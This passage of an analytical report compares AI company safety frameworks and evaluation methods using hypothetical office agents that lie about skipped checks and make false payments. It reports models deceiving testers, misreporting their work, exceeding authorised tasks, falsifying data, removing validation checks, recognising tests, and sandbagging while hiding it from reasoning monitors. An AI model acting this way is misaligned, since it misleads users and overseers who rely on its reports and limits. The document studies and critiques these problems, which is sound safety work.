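A defender of these thresholds can reply that hiding an ability is difficult. A model has to recognise that it is being tested, work out that a low score would suit its purposes and then fail convincingly. Early models can't do this, so a company that tests often enough should see stealth improving before a model can conceal it. This argument is good if ability grows gradually and the company tests every model in the series, but weaker if ability jumps suddenly or the company buys or distils a model whose predecessors it never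 tested. However a threshold is worded, only evidence can show how well existing tests work on models that recognise them.

OpenAI's suggestion of a conservative upper bound is probably the best response. Like a wider safety margin under the European Code, it could put even Agent A over a limit, and it's the only obvious way A's dishonesty could push it past a capability threshold. A's developer could object that getting caught shows A's stealth is poor, but the testers can't tell whether A also told lies they missed.

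Stealth also depends on who is watching. A's lies were obvious to professional testers who read complete logs of its actions, but a customer with twelve employees will have much weaker oversight. Suppose A makes 20 false payments in a year and the customer checks a random 2% of payments. The chance that the customer checks none of the false ones is 0.98^20, or about 67%. Google defines stealth as the ability to get round "basic oversight mechanisms", but doesn't specify whose. A developer could make the test more useful by measuring stealth against the weakest oversight it expects its customers to have.

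### When every frontier model is over the line

Models are getting better at long tasks and more aware of their surroundings, so every frontier model will probably eventually reach Google's stealth level. Nobody could then use the level to decide which of those models to trust, because honest and deceitful models would both be above it. The same is true of OpenAI's second tier.

Google's rule handles this better than it might seem to. If the answer to its first question is always yes, the developer has to answer the second and third questions for every new frontier model, and evidence about aims becomes relevant to all of these models. The developer would need either effective safeguards or good reason to think the model's propensities were safe.

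The decision would then depend on what "very unlikely" means. Google doesn't give a number and leaves the judgment to its own governance bodies. A company that accepts a 5% chance that a model has dangerous propensities can release many more models without safeguards than one that accepts only 0.1%, yet both could say they follow the same rule. A capability threshold also lets a developer put off asking about a model's aims until the model is stealthy, when it may be able to mislead the people who ask.

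A company could avoid some of this by skipping the test and assuming that each new frontier model has reached the stealth level. Google's definition makes that easy, since a model reaches the level if Google can't rule out the danger. Models would gain nothing from hiding their stealth, and testers could spend their time on the safeguards. The main drawback is running those safeguards on models that don't need them. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation used by the models it monitors. That is a lot of computation to add for a harmless model, but perhaps not for an agent that can make payments.

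This wouldn't affect Agent A, which is below the frontier. A company would have to treat the deception itself as a reason to apply safeguards, and neither Google nor OpenAI has written a threshold for that.

### Which thresholds the three agents reach

The table assumes that the developers of all three agents have adopted each framework as their own.

| Agent | Google, version 3.1 | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* |
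|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reaches no level; deemed acceptable | Reaches no threshold | Roughly tier 1; release depends on residual risk |
| B | Reaches the stealth level; needs safeguards because of its deception | Reaches no threshold | Tier 2 or 3; release depends on residual risk |
| C | Same as B | Same as B | Outside the framework unless the European Commission designates C |

Google's framework is the only one of the three that clearly slows B. The developer would have to show that safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and couldn't release B to the public until its own reviewers agreed. B's clean twin might avoid this if the developer could argue convincingly that the twin's propensities were safe. A and its clean twin would both pass without further safeguards, and since A is weaker than B, the company might not give it the full set of tests.

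The *Preparedness Framework* treats all three agents like their clean twins. Its safeguards don't apply to them because none has High capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. The framework would let B's developer sell it immediately, although OpenAI's newer reviews at each stage of development would still examine all three agents.

Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, B's tier gives its developer a reason to examine the residual risk closely, and B's deception gives the developer a reason to estimate that risk as higher than its twin's. Whether B is held back would depend on a limit that OpenAI hasn't published. The framework doesn't cover C, because it applies only to models within the scope of the Californian and European laws, and C was trained with too little computation to qualify. The other two frameworks have no fixed compute threshold, so the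 small firm could apply them to C, but nothing obliges it to adopt either one.

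## Company rules that ask for evidence about a model's aims

Some company rules come closer than others to testing a model's alignment directly, though neither Google nor OpenAI has a threshold that a model reaches by deceiving its testers. Anthropic's rules used to require an argument about misalignment once a model was capable enough, and the company now publishes such arguments every few months. xAI, which makes the Grok models, set a maximum rate at which its models may lie. OpenAI has started to ask for evidence of alignment before a model moves to the next stage of development.

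### Anthropic's affirmative case

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4. According to GovAI, a model crossed it if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to write an affirmative case. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), the case had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels.

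This put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which would have had to explain why a model with bad aims was unlikely to do serious damage. But it did not have to explain this for a model that could do almost all, but not all, of a junior researcher's work, even if the model lied often.

A lot therefore depended on whether a model had crossed the threshold, which Anthropic found increasingly hard to establish. By the time of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, confidently ruling it out required assessments that Anthropic called "more subjective than we would like". When it launched Opus 4.5, the company promised a sabotage risk report on every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. In February 2026 it judged that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold but still published a report on it.

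So uncertainty about what a model could do led Anthropic to examine what the model's aims might be. The new trigger was also easier to apply, because one model is often plainly better than another on the same tests, while deciding whether a model can replace a junior researcher requires deciding what junior researchers actually do. The promise still didn't cover weaker models. If Anthropic had developed Agent A, the agent's lies alone would not have required a sabotage report.

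Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 report, version 3.0 of the policy replaced this arrangement. The new version has a single threshold for AI research, at which a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic had previously described AI R&D-5, the level above AI R&D-4, this way. Version 3.1 clarified that the threshold refers to progress in AI's overall abilities, so doubling each researcher's output isn't enough if, say, a shortage of chips keeps progress at the old speed.

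Anthropic no longer commits to an affirmative case at any level. GovAI notes that the policy's recommendations for the whole industry do include a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely.

Version 3.0 also added a threshold for high-stakes sabotage. It covers models that a developer relies on heavily and gives extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least some ability to act autonomously and covertly. According to GovAI, the danger is that such a model could manipulate the training or deployment of its successors. This threshold is unusual among company thresholds because it depends on access as well as ability, so a firm could push a model over it without further training by giving it more permissions.

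Once models meet the threshold, Anthropic must publish details of their capabilities and of how it monitors them, but it doesn't have to show that their aims are good or hold them back if it can't. The threshold also seems to be written for assets inside an AI company. An office agent that pays a dentist's invoices has access to something valuable, but it can't influence how anyone trains the next model.

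### The argument in the August 2026 risk report

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. The August report, *Risk Report* (2026), treats misalignment in high-stakes settings as the first threat and focuses on Mythos 5 and an unnamed "Model 2".

The argument depends on two distinctions. One is between misalignment that Anthropic knows about and misalignment that it doesn't. The other is between pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour nearly everywhere, and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in particular situations. Anthropic then makes eight claims:

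1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment.
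7. Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways in which harm could happen.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately engineered a misaligned model is low.

The first claim is a weak form of the inability argument, applied to what a model could do in secret. The fifth claim covers several cases separately, including reversible harm, irreversible harm, and "diffuse sandbagging", where a model does slightly worse than it could on many tasks.

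The third and sixth claims matter most for a model with doubtful aims. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 60%. The chance that a model is thoroughly misaligned and the safeguards fail is then 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%. If the first figure should have been 20%, the chance is 8%. The conclusion depends heavily on the third claim because Anthropic has only moderate confidence in the safeguards if that claim is wrong.

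Anthropic supports the third claim with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training processes, an examination of how it trained these models, and its alignment assessment of the finished models. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but Anthropic combines them to reach "very unlikely".

Whether combining several kinds of evidence works depends on how independent they are. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the model is misaligned in this way, which is odds of 3 to 7, and each kind of evidence is three times as likely to turn up if the model is fine as if it is misaligned. Four independent kinds would divide the odds by 81 and leave a chance of about 0.5%. If all four were the same evidence in different forms, they would divide the odds only by 3 and leave a chance of 12.5%.

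Some overlap seems likely, because a model that could recognise tests might look good in its alignment assessment, and earlier models might have looked good for the same reason. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It adds that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it thinks, that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

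According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment. The review could be useful if Claude found a mistake in the reasoning, but its approval is weak evidence when the question is whether Claude models can be trusted.

The lies told by Agents A and B belong, I think, in two places in this argument. Their developer could describe them as known misalignment, which falls under the second and fifth claims, and argue that a few false statements about office work do limited harm. But nobody can explain the lies, so they might also be the first signs of some deeper, unknown misalignment, which makes them evidence against the third claim. I think a developer that counted them only as known misalignment would make its argument look stronger than it is.

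Anthropic also judges that its customers' use of its models is less likely to cause catastrophic harm than its own use. This is plausible for catastrophic harm, since a model inside the company could interfere with its successors, which a model in an accounts department mostly can't do. As a result, the analysis concentrates on settings quite unlike those where our agents would work.

### What Anthropic did when the research threshold came into view

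In November 2026 METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the threshold for dramatic acceleration had apparently already been crossed.

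Anthropic seems to have agreed. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) says that the company changed "may imminently meet" the threshold to "has met" it in the filing for its stock market listing, and that it had activated part of its policy. Techkoll is a Swedish site that publishes AI-written articles, and it took both claims from other outlets, so they need confirming.

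A model that doubles the pace of AI progress would almost certainly have crossed the old AI R&D-4 threshold too, which would have required Anthropic to make an affirmative case about misalignment. If the claims are right, it is unfortunate that Anthropic had dropped this requirement nine months earlier. According to GovAI, version 3.0 commits Anthropic to pursuing the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap when a model reaches the research threshold. The company may well have produced much of the same analysis, since its risk reports discuss misalignment, but it no longer had to reach an acceptable result.

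Then, on 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said safety and security measures had to keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is a far stronger step than publishing a report, and apparently a voluntary one. Anthropic had stated in version 3.1 of its policy that it could pause whenever it thought appropriate, even when the policy didn't require it. Because the stated reason is the pace of development, the pause would apply to a new advanced model whether or not it had lied.

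### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 had a much simpler rule. The company would release a model only if its rate of dishonesty on a benchmark called MASK was below one in two. No capability threshold came first. On paper, a weak model that lied too often would have been as unfit for release as a strong one.

Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built MASK in 2025 to separate lying from being wrong. Earlier honesty tests often checked whether a model's statements were true, so a model could improve its score by learning more facts. MASK first asks a model neutral questions, in several ways, to find out what it believes. It then asks again in a situation that gives the model a reason to lie, and compares the answers.

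Suppose a manufacturer has recalled a heater. The testers first ask a model about the recall. They then tell it to act as the manufacturer's press officer, and a customer asks it the same question.

| Neutral answer | Answer to the customer | How MASK treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled | Recalled | Honest and correct |
| Recalled | Not recalled | A lie |
| Not recalled | Not recalled | Honest but mistaken |
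| Not recalled | Recalled | A lie, although the statement is true |
| Recalled | Avoids the question | Evasive, but not a lie |

This method tests a model's honesty without having to settle what goes on inside the model. It requires only that the model give consistent answers when nothing is at stake.

The 50% limit is very loose. On 1,000 questions, a model could lie 499 times and pass. Dodging questions makes passing even easier. A model that lied 450 times, told the truth 50 times and dodged the other 500 questions would have a dishonesty rate of 45%, even though nine in ten of its clear answers were lies. A model slightly over the limit could also pass by chance. If its true rate was 51%, it would score below 50% on a random set of 1,000 such questions about a quarter of the time.

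In xAI's favour, MASK's questions are designed to elicit lies, so a rate of 45% doesn't mean that a model will lie to users nearly half the time. But it's hard to see why 50% is the right limit. If the worry is losing control of a model, the lies that matter are the ones it tells its supervisors, and a supervisor who gets false answers 49% of the time can hardly use them.

MASK would also probably miss what Agent A did. Agent A said it had done checks that it had skipped, during real office work and without being asked to play a role. A model might stay honest when a fictional employer wants it to deny a recall and still misreport its own work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's argument about questionnaires applies here too, since MASK tests what a model writes in a conversation, not what an agent does with its tools.

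The limit may no longer apply in December 2026, because California's law lets xAI revise its framework. Anyone relying on the figure should check the current version.

### OpenAI's safety cases and staged reviews

OpenAI took a different approach in September 2026 by calling for safety cases during reinforcement learning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to industries where failures can kill people. OpenAI accepts that it can't yet make a safety case for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

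The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of the measures. Developers should check training tasks for loopholes that would let a model earn rewards by cheating, and penalise models that try to exploit them. The automated graders that assign rewards shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model could then learn to write reasoning that scores well, making it harder for monitors to catch harmful plans. Developers should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do.

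OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested and to set "blocking thresholds" for this, a measure that is close to an alignment trigger. A developer might, for instance, stop a run if the model's reasoning mentioned a possible test in more than 5% of episodes. A model could cross that threshold without having any dangerous ability or doing anything wrong, since an honest model might also notice a test. But the developer would have lost some of its evidence about how the model behaves when unobserved.

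OpenAI had already stopped training for a similar reason. In August it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller runs to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Doubt about alignment caused this delay fairly directly. But the delay followed the attack on Hugging Face and signs of Critical cyber capability in Astra, and without those events the training might have gone ahead.

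The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. The staged reviews that OpenAI described in November cover the rest of a model's development and use. In the research stage, the company assumes that it can't fully rely on a model's alignment, so it trains frontier models in sandboxes with no live internet access. It tests the sandboxes by having its strongest models try to break out. Once employees or customers use a model for real work, the model needs wider access, and OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

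The same evidence about a model's aims can be good enough at one stage and too weak at the next. While Agent B handles imaginary invoices in a sandbox, its developer can tolerate a lot of doubt about its aims. Once B has access to a customer's bank account, somebody loses money if B gives a false reason for a payment. A review just before B gets that access is therefore well timed.

Reviewers judge the protections together, so strong monitoring can make up for weak evidence of alignment. OpenAI hasn't published a minimum for either, which leaves the standard a model has to meet unclear even though the trigger is clear. OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board "may" take part in these decisions.

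### Whether a rule stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet the standard, and OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch it in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking first. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model used outside tools when doing so was unsafe.

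Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. The model had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task got hard, but an agent that keeps going despite obstacles may also keep going when it lacks permission. If that explains what the testers saw, the model could have behaved as it did without a hidden aim. OpenAI still shelved it for its conduct, which was much like that of our three agents.

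It's hard to find a published rule that required this. The *Preparedness Framework* very likely applied, since the model's predecessor had a Critical cyber rating. But the framework would have let OpenAI respond with tighter monitoring or fewer permissions, and OpenAI had released the predecessor under the same version. Jain's reasons were that the model fell short on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done, and the framework has no pass mark for either.

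OpenAI may have had an unpublished written pass mark. Jain did speak of a "bar", and in November the company cited the model as one it had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. From outside, though, the decision looks like a matter of judgement. Even OpenAI's written process leaves the final decision to the judgement of the company's leaders.

OpenAI judged well in this case, and it may have caught a problem that a rule would not have covered. Few people writing a framework in 2025 would have thought to ban a model for being overeager and vague about its work. But an outsider can't predict the next decision from this one. Testers found more deception than in the previous model, but OpenAI hasn't said how much more was too much, or whether it would have decided the same way if a rival had been about to launch. By 17 November, about seven weeks later, it had released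 a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to a Techkoll headline. A published pass mark would have let customers see what had improved.

### Who judges the evidence, and how much is enough

All of these rules leave the company to assess itself. GovAI complains that Anthropic sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its reports. Under version 3.0, an outsider had to review a risk report only if it covered a "highly capable" model and Anthropic considered the report significantly redacted. GovAI calls the first condition a very high bar. Anthropic answered that no well-established organisations existed to do more. GovAI replied that Anthropic could help create them by promising to use them.

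Both companies have since taken small steps toward outside review. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

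This improves who sees the evidence, but it doesn't appear to give any of the four a veto. The METR study of Anthropic also shows how access can fall short of public scrutiny. METR saw sensitive internal data and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic redacted much of the published version. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

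Another complaint is that nobody has said how sure a company must be. Anthropic's old rule referred to "acceptable levels" of risk and its new one to a "strong argument", while OpenAI asks whether protections are "sufficient". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi concludes that the policy is a plan of action that rests on trust, and doesn't expect it to bind the company in any important way.

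xAI's limit is a warning against fixing this with just any number. Its rule is precise, and much less demanding than a competent reviewer would be. A company could do better by stating what its words mean, for example that "very unlikely" is a chance below 1%, and by naming in advance a finding that would change its mind. Readers could then disagree with the estimate while at least knowing what the company had claimed.

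The most vocal objection is to Anthropic's decision in version 3.0 to drop its commitment to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in its policy document that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. In an earlier post on the new policy, Zvi credits the company with admitting the change but maintains that it broke promises people had relied on.

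GovAI was negative at first but later decided that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. It points out that the old policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was passing the same thresholds without equivalent ones. GovAI's view depends heavily on whether Anthropic would ever have paused. GovAI thought this was unlikely, but the company's pause in November suggests that it was more willing than GovAI expected. The pause also makes the argument from competition look weaker, because Anthropic stopped releasing new advanced models without any binding promise from its rivals. But Anthropic can resume whenever it likes, which the old commitment was supposed to prevent.

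Anthropic also argued that burdensome triggers distort the evidence, because a company has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so would require expensive safeguards or a pause. A rule that stopped any model caught deceiving its testers would have the same problem, since the developer runs most of the tests and could look less hard for deception. Anthropic's sabotage reports partly avoided this problem because they were required for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the company found deception.

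### How the three agents fare

The table assumes that each agent's developer has adopted each company's rules as its own, and that xAI's limit still stands.

| Agent | Anthropic, version 3 | xAI's limit | OpenAI's staged reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Covered by risk reports; no bar on release | Passes unless it lies on at least half of MASK | Reviewed before release; could fail for misreporting its work |
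| B | As A, with more attention to covert ability; the November pause would hold it back | Same as A | Reviewed before release; more likely to fail than A |
| C | Same as B | Same as A | Same as B |

Anthropic's old requirement for an affirmative case would not have applied to any of the agents, because A isn't good enough to replace a researcher and B and C can't program. Under version 3, the lies make the risk report harder to write but don't change whether the developer may release the agent. The November pause would stop B and C along with their clean twins, but A might not be advanced enough for it to apply. xAI's rule could in principle stop all three for lying, but MASK doesn't test the kind of lying they did, so they and their twins would probably all pass.

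OpenAI's reviews are the most likely to treat an agent differently from its twin. Reviewers who followed the precedent of GPT-6.1 Astra would have good reason to hold back all three agents, even A, because an office assistant that reports checks it never made fails to tell users accurately what it has done. But nothing published requires them to, and they could decide that close monitoring was enough and release A before anyone had explained its lies. C's developer doesn't have to hold such a review, and if it did, the reviewers would work for a small firm whose income might depend on selling C.

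## How far tests can settle what a model aims at

Anyone reviewing Agent A or B before release will want to know why it lied. Developers, auditors and researchers can test whether the model is able to deceive its overseers, give it chances to misbehave and count how often it takes them, search for hidden aims, study its internal activity, and monitor it in real use. These methods have caught plenty of misconduct, but they are much better at detecting it than at ruling it out, and the gap is growing as models become more capable.

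### Tests of ability and tests of conduct

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which presents the kind of ability tests that Google's stealth threshold needs. Five tests measure whether a model can reason about oversight and get around it. Eleven measure whether it can reason about itself and its deployment in order to get something done. The team argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to do severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing an aim its developer didn't intend. None of the frontier models they tested showed a worrying level of either ability.

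This is an inability argument, so it works only while models keep failing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) suggests that they may soon stop failing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured how difficult a maths problem can be before a model needs to write down its reasoning to solve it. Astra's predecessor, Sol, solved problems with a time rating of 3.6 minutes about half the time, while Astra did equally well on problems rated at 30.9 minutes. The more a model can work out silently, the less a monitor learns from reading its reasoning. AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, and it didn't test whether Astra actually evades monitors.

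Tests of conduct measure propensity instead. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about rules against covert action before acting, then tested them on 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks. The rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

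The researchers didn't claim to have fixed the models' aims. A few serious failures remained, and the models often mentioned in their reasoning that someone might be testing them. Experiments that manipulated this belief showed that it lowered the rate of covert action, so some of the improvement may have come from models noticing the test.

A year later, Apollo spent three days testing a near-final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified nothing in another 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do.

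AISI put Astra in a simulated hacking contest in which someone seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled it out more clearly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. Astra often thought about what was in scope and went ahead anyway, but it also often suspected, correctly, that the targets were simulated. AISI couldn't yet tell how much that suspicion affected Astra's behaviour.

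OpenAI's tests in simulated workplaces are closer to the work our agents would do. Testers gave the models ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, then counted the harm. Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests and Astra in 6.8%. A written policy on when to ask the user for approval lowered the rates to 7.4% and 4.3%. Giving Sol the policy reduced unauthorised transactions almost as much as OpenAI's work on a new model, Astra, did.

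Results like these can help someone decide whether to give an agent a payment account. But they describe how often a model does something under particular instructions. If a sentence or two can change the rate thirtyfold, it's hard to treat the rate as a measure of what the model aims at.

### Looking for the aim behind the conduct

Several aims can explain the same behaviour. Suppose Agent A reports running checks that it skipped. It may have learned that graders reward work that looks finished, it may have lost track of what it did, or it may want to avoid scrutiny for some other purpose. If testers make the checks trivially quick and A still skips them, saving effort probably isn't the reason, but many other explanations remain. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) calls this a fundamental ambiguity in inferring a model's objectives from its behaviour. Its method gives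 a range of possible objectives with a measure of uncertainty, whereas older methods gave one overconfident answer.

Auditors try to narrow the range by searching widely. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) describes an experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a hidden objective into a model and asked separate teams to find it, using prompts and tools for examining the model's internals. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale, using an AI agent to investigate 56 models, each with an implanted hidden behaviour.

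How often the investigator succeeded depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. It succeeded more often with models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents than with those that had learned it from demonstrations. Better training against confessing made the models even harder to audit. The success rate on implanted behaviours may therefore be a poor guide to how reliably audits catch aims that arise by accident in ordinary training. Nobody has a collection of naturally misaligned models with known aims on which to check this.

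OpenAI now audits its models with AI agents that have a lot of computing power and instructions to find faults. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), these audits have found models that used other people's credentials, removed validation checks that were in their way and fabricated records without telling the user. These findings all concern conduct, and an audit of Agent B might well turn up more false payments without explaining the ones its developer already knows about.

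Studying a model's internals could in principle get closer to the cause of its behavior. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads some property from the model's internal activity, or alter that activity and see whether the model behaves differently. The property they have studied most in this context is whether the model represents its situation as a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Hua and colleagues in which altering a model's internal activity made it behave more as it would in real use.

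This helps with one big problem in behavioural testing, but a probe for "this is a test" is much easier to build than a probe for "I want to keep control of the money". Researchers can train the first on thousands of examples of tests and real conversations, but they have no confirmed natural examples for the second. Outside testers usually can't do this work because companies rarely let them see a closed model's internal activity.

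### Watching a model in real use

Monitoring real use avoids the artificiality of a test, but by then the agent already has access to the customer's money. OpenAI tries to get some of the benefit earlier by simulating deployment. It took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work and had Sol and Astra each redo the final step, while another model simulated the tools.

OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) for serious misconduct, such as deleting data without approval. The monitor also has a higher level for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. It has assigned that level only by mistake or in artificial cases that OpenAI created to test the monitor.

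The evidence from realistic work is mostly about overreach, and OpenAI attributes most of it to models that are too eager to finish a task or interpret their permissions too broadly. This is reassuring about the models in use today, though a monitor would tend to miss a plan that a model hid well.

### When a model recognises the test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model to classify them. A model's score can be read as the chance that it ranks a random test record as more test-like than a random real-use record, so guessing would give 50%. The weakest models scored 76% and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 89%. Within each company's range, the newest model scored highest.

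These scores measure what a model can do when someone asks it directly. They also depend on the model answering honestly, which Li and colleagues couldn't check. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also detect tests.

What matters more is how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. The measured effects are large, and they go in both directions:

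- A preprint from India tested ten mostly older models on everyday dilemmas. They followed a rule more often when told that someone might be monitoring them, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model, according to Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*.
- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one sentence to a test to tell Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.
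- OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models on a test of whether they respect warnings with similar cases from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 points.

That last result is the opposite of what people usually fear. Infobae reports that Hsu and Arnesen attribute it to the models' guesses about the purpose of the test, which mattered more than whether they noticed the test. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings respected them 61.3% of the time, compared with only 22.8% for models that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because those models took the warning for a trick. The researchers matched tests to real cases only roughly, and six models is a small sample.

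A developer therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from a good result. It would have to know what the model believed about each test and how that belief affected the model's behavior. Anthropic measures the belief fairly carefully. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that investigators studied the internals of Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that awareness of being in a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the choices better or worse.

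More realistic tests help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) copied the tools and habits of a real coding assistant so closely that, on ordinary tasks, the best of the models they asked identified the simulation only 62% of the time. But when the task offered a chance to sabotage safety research, the models still found it more test-like than real work. This may be unavoidable, because very high-stakes tasks look suspicious to a model that rarely gets them. Newer models may also recognize simulations that current ones mistake for real work.

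Some evaluators have themselves concluded that their tests provide little evidence about a model's alignment. Astra mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo believes that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw aren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had so little time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites another case from an Anthropic document, in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment for much the same reason.

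### Low scores on purpose, and good scores from training

A model can also mislead its testers by doing worse than it could. When OpenAI told Sol and Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. If a capability threshold had been set at 80%, deliberately getting about one question in six wrong would have put the score below it.

OpenAI then told the models to hide what they were doing. A monitor that read their reasoning still caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. Astra was following instructions, so this shows that it can hide such errors but doesn't suggest that it would do so unasked. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model did try to underperform covertly.

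Training a model against a known kind of misbehaviour can stop it from misbehaving or lead it to misbehave in ways the test doesn't check. The test that revealed the misbehaviour can't distinguish these outcomes. Similarly, if the bookkeeper's firm starts dismissing people for altered dates, it will soon find fewer altered dates, partly because some staff have become honest and partly because others have switched to misconduct the auditor doesn't check.

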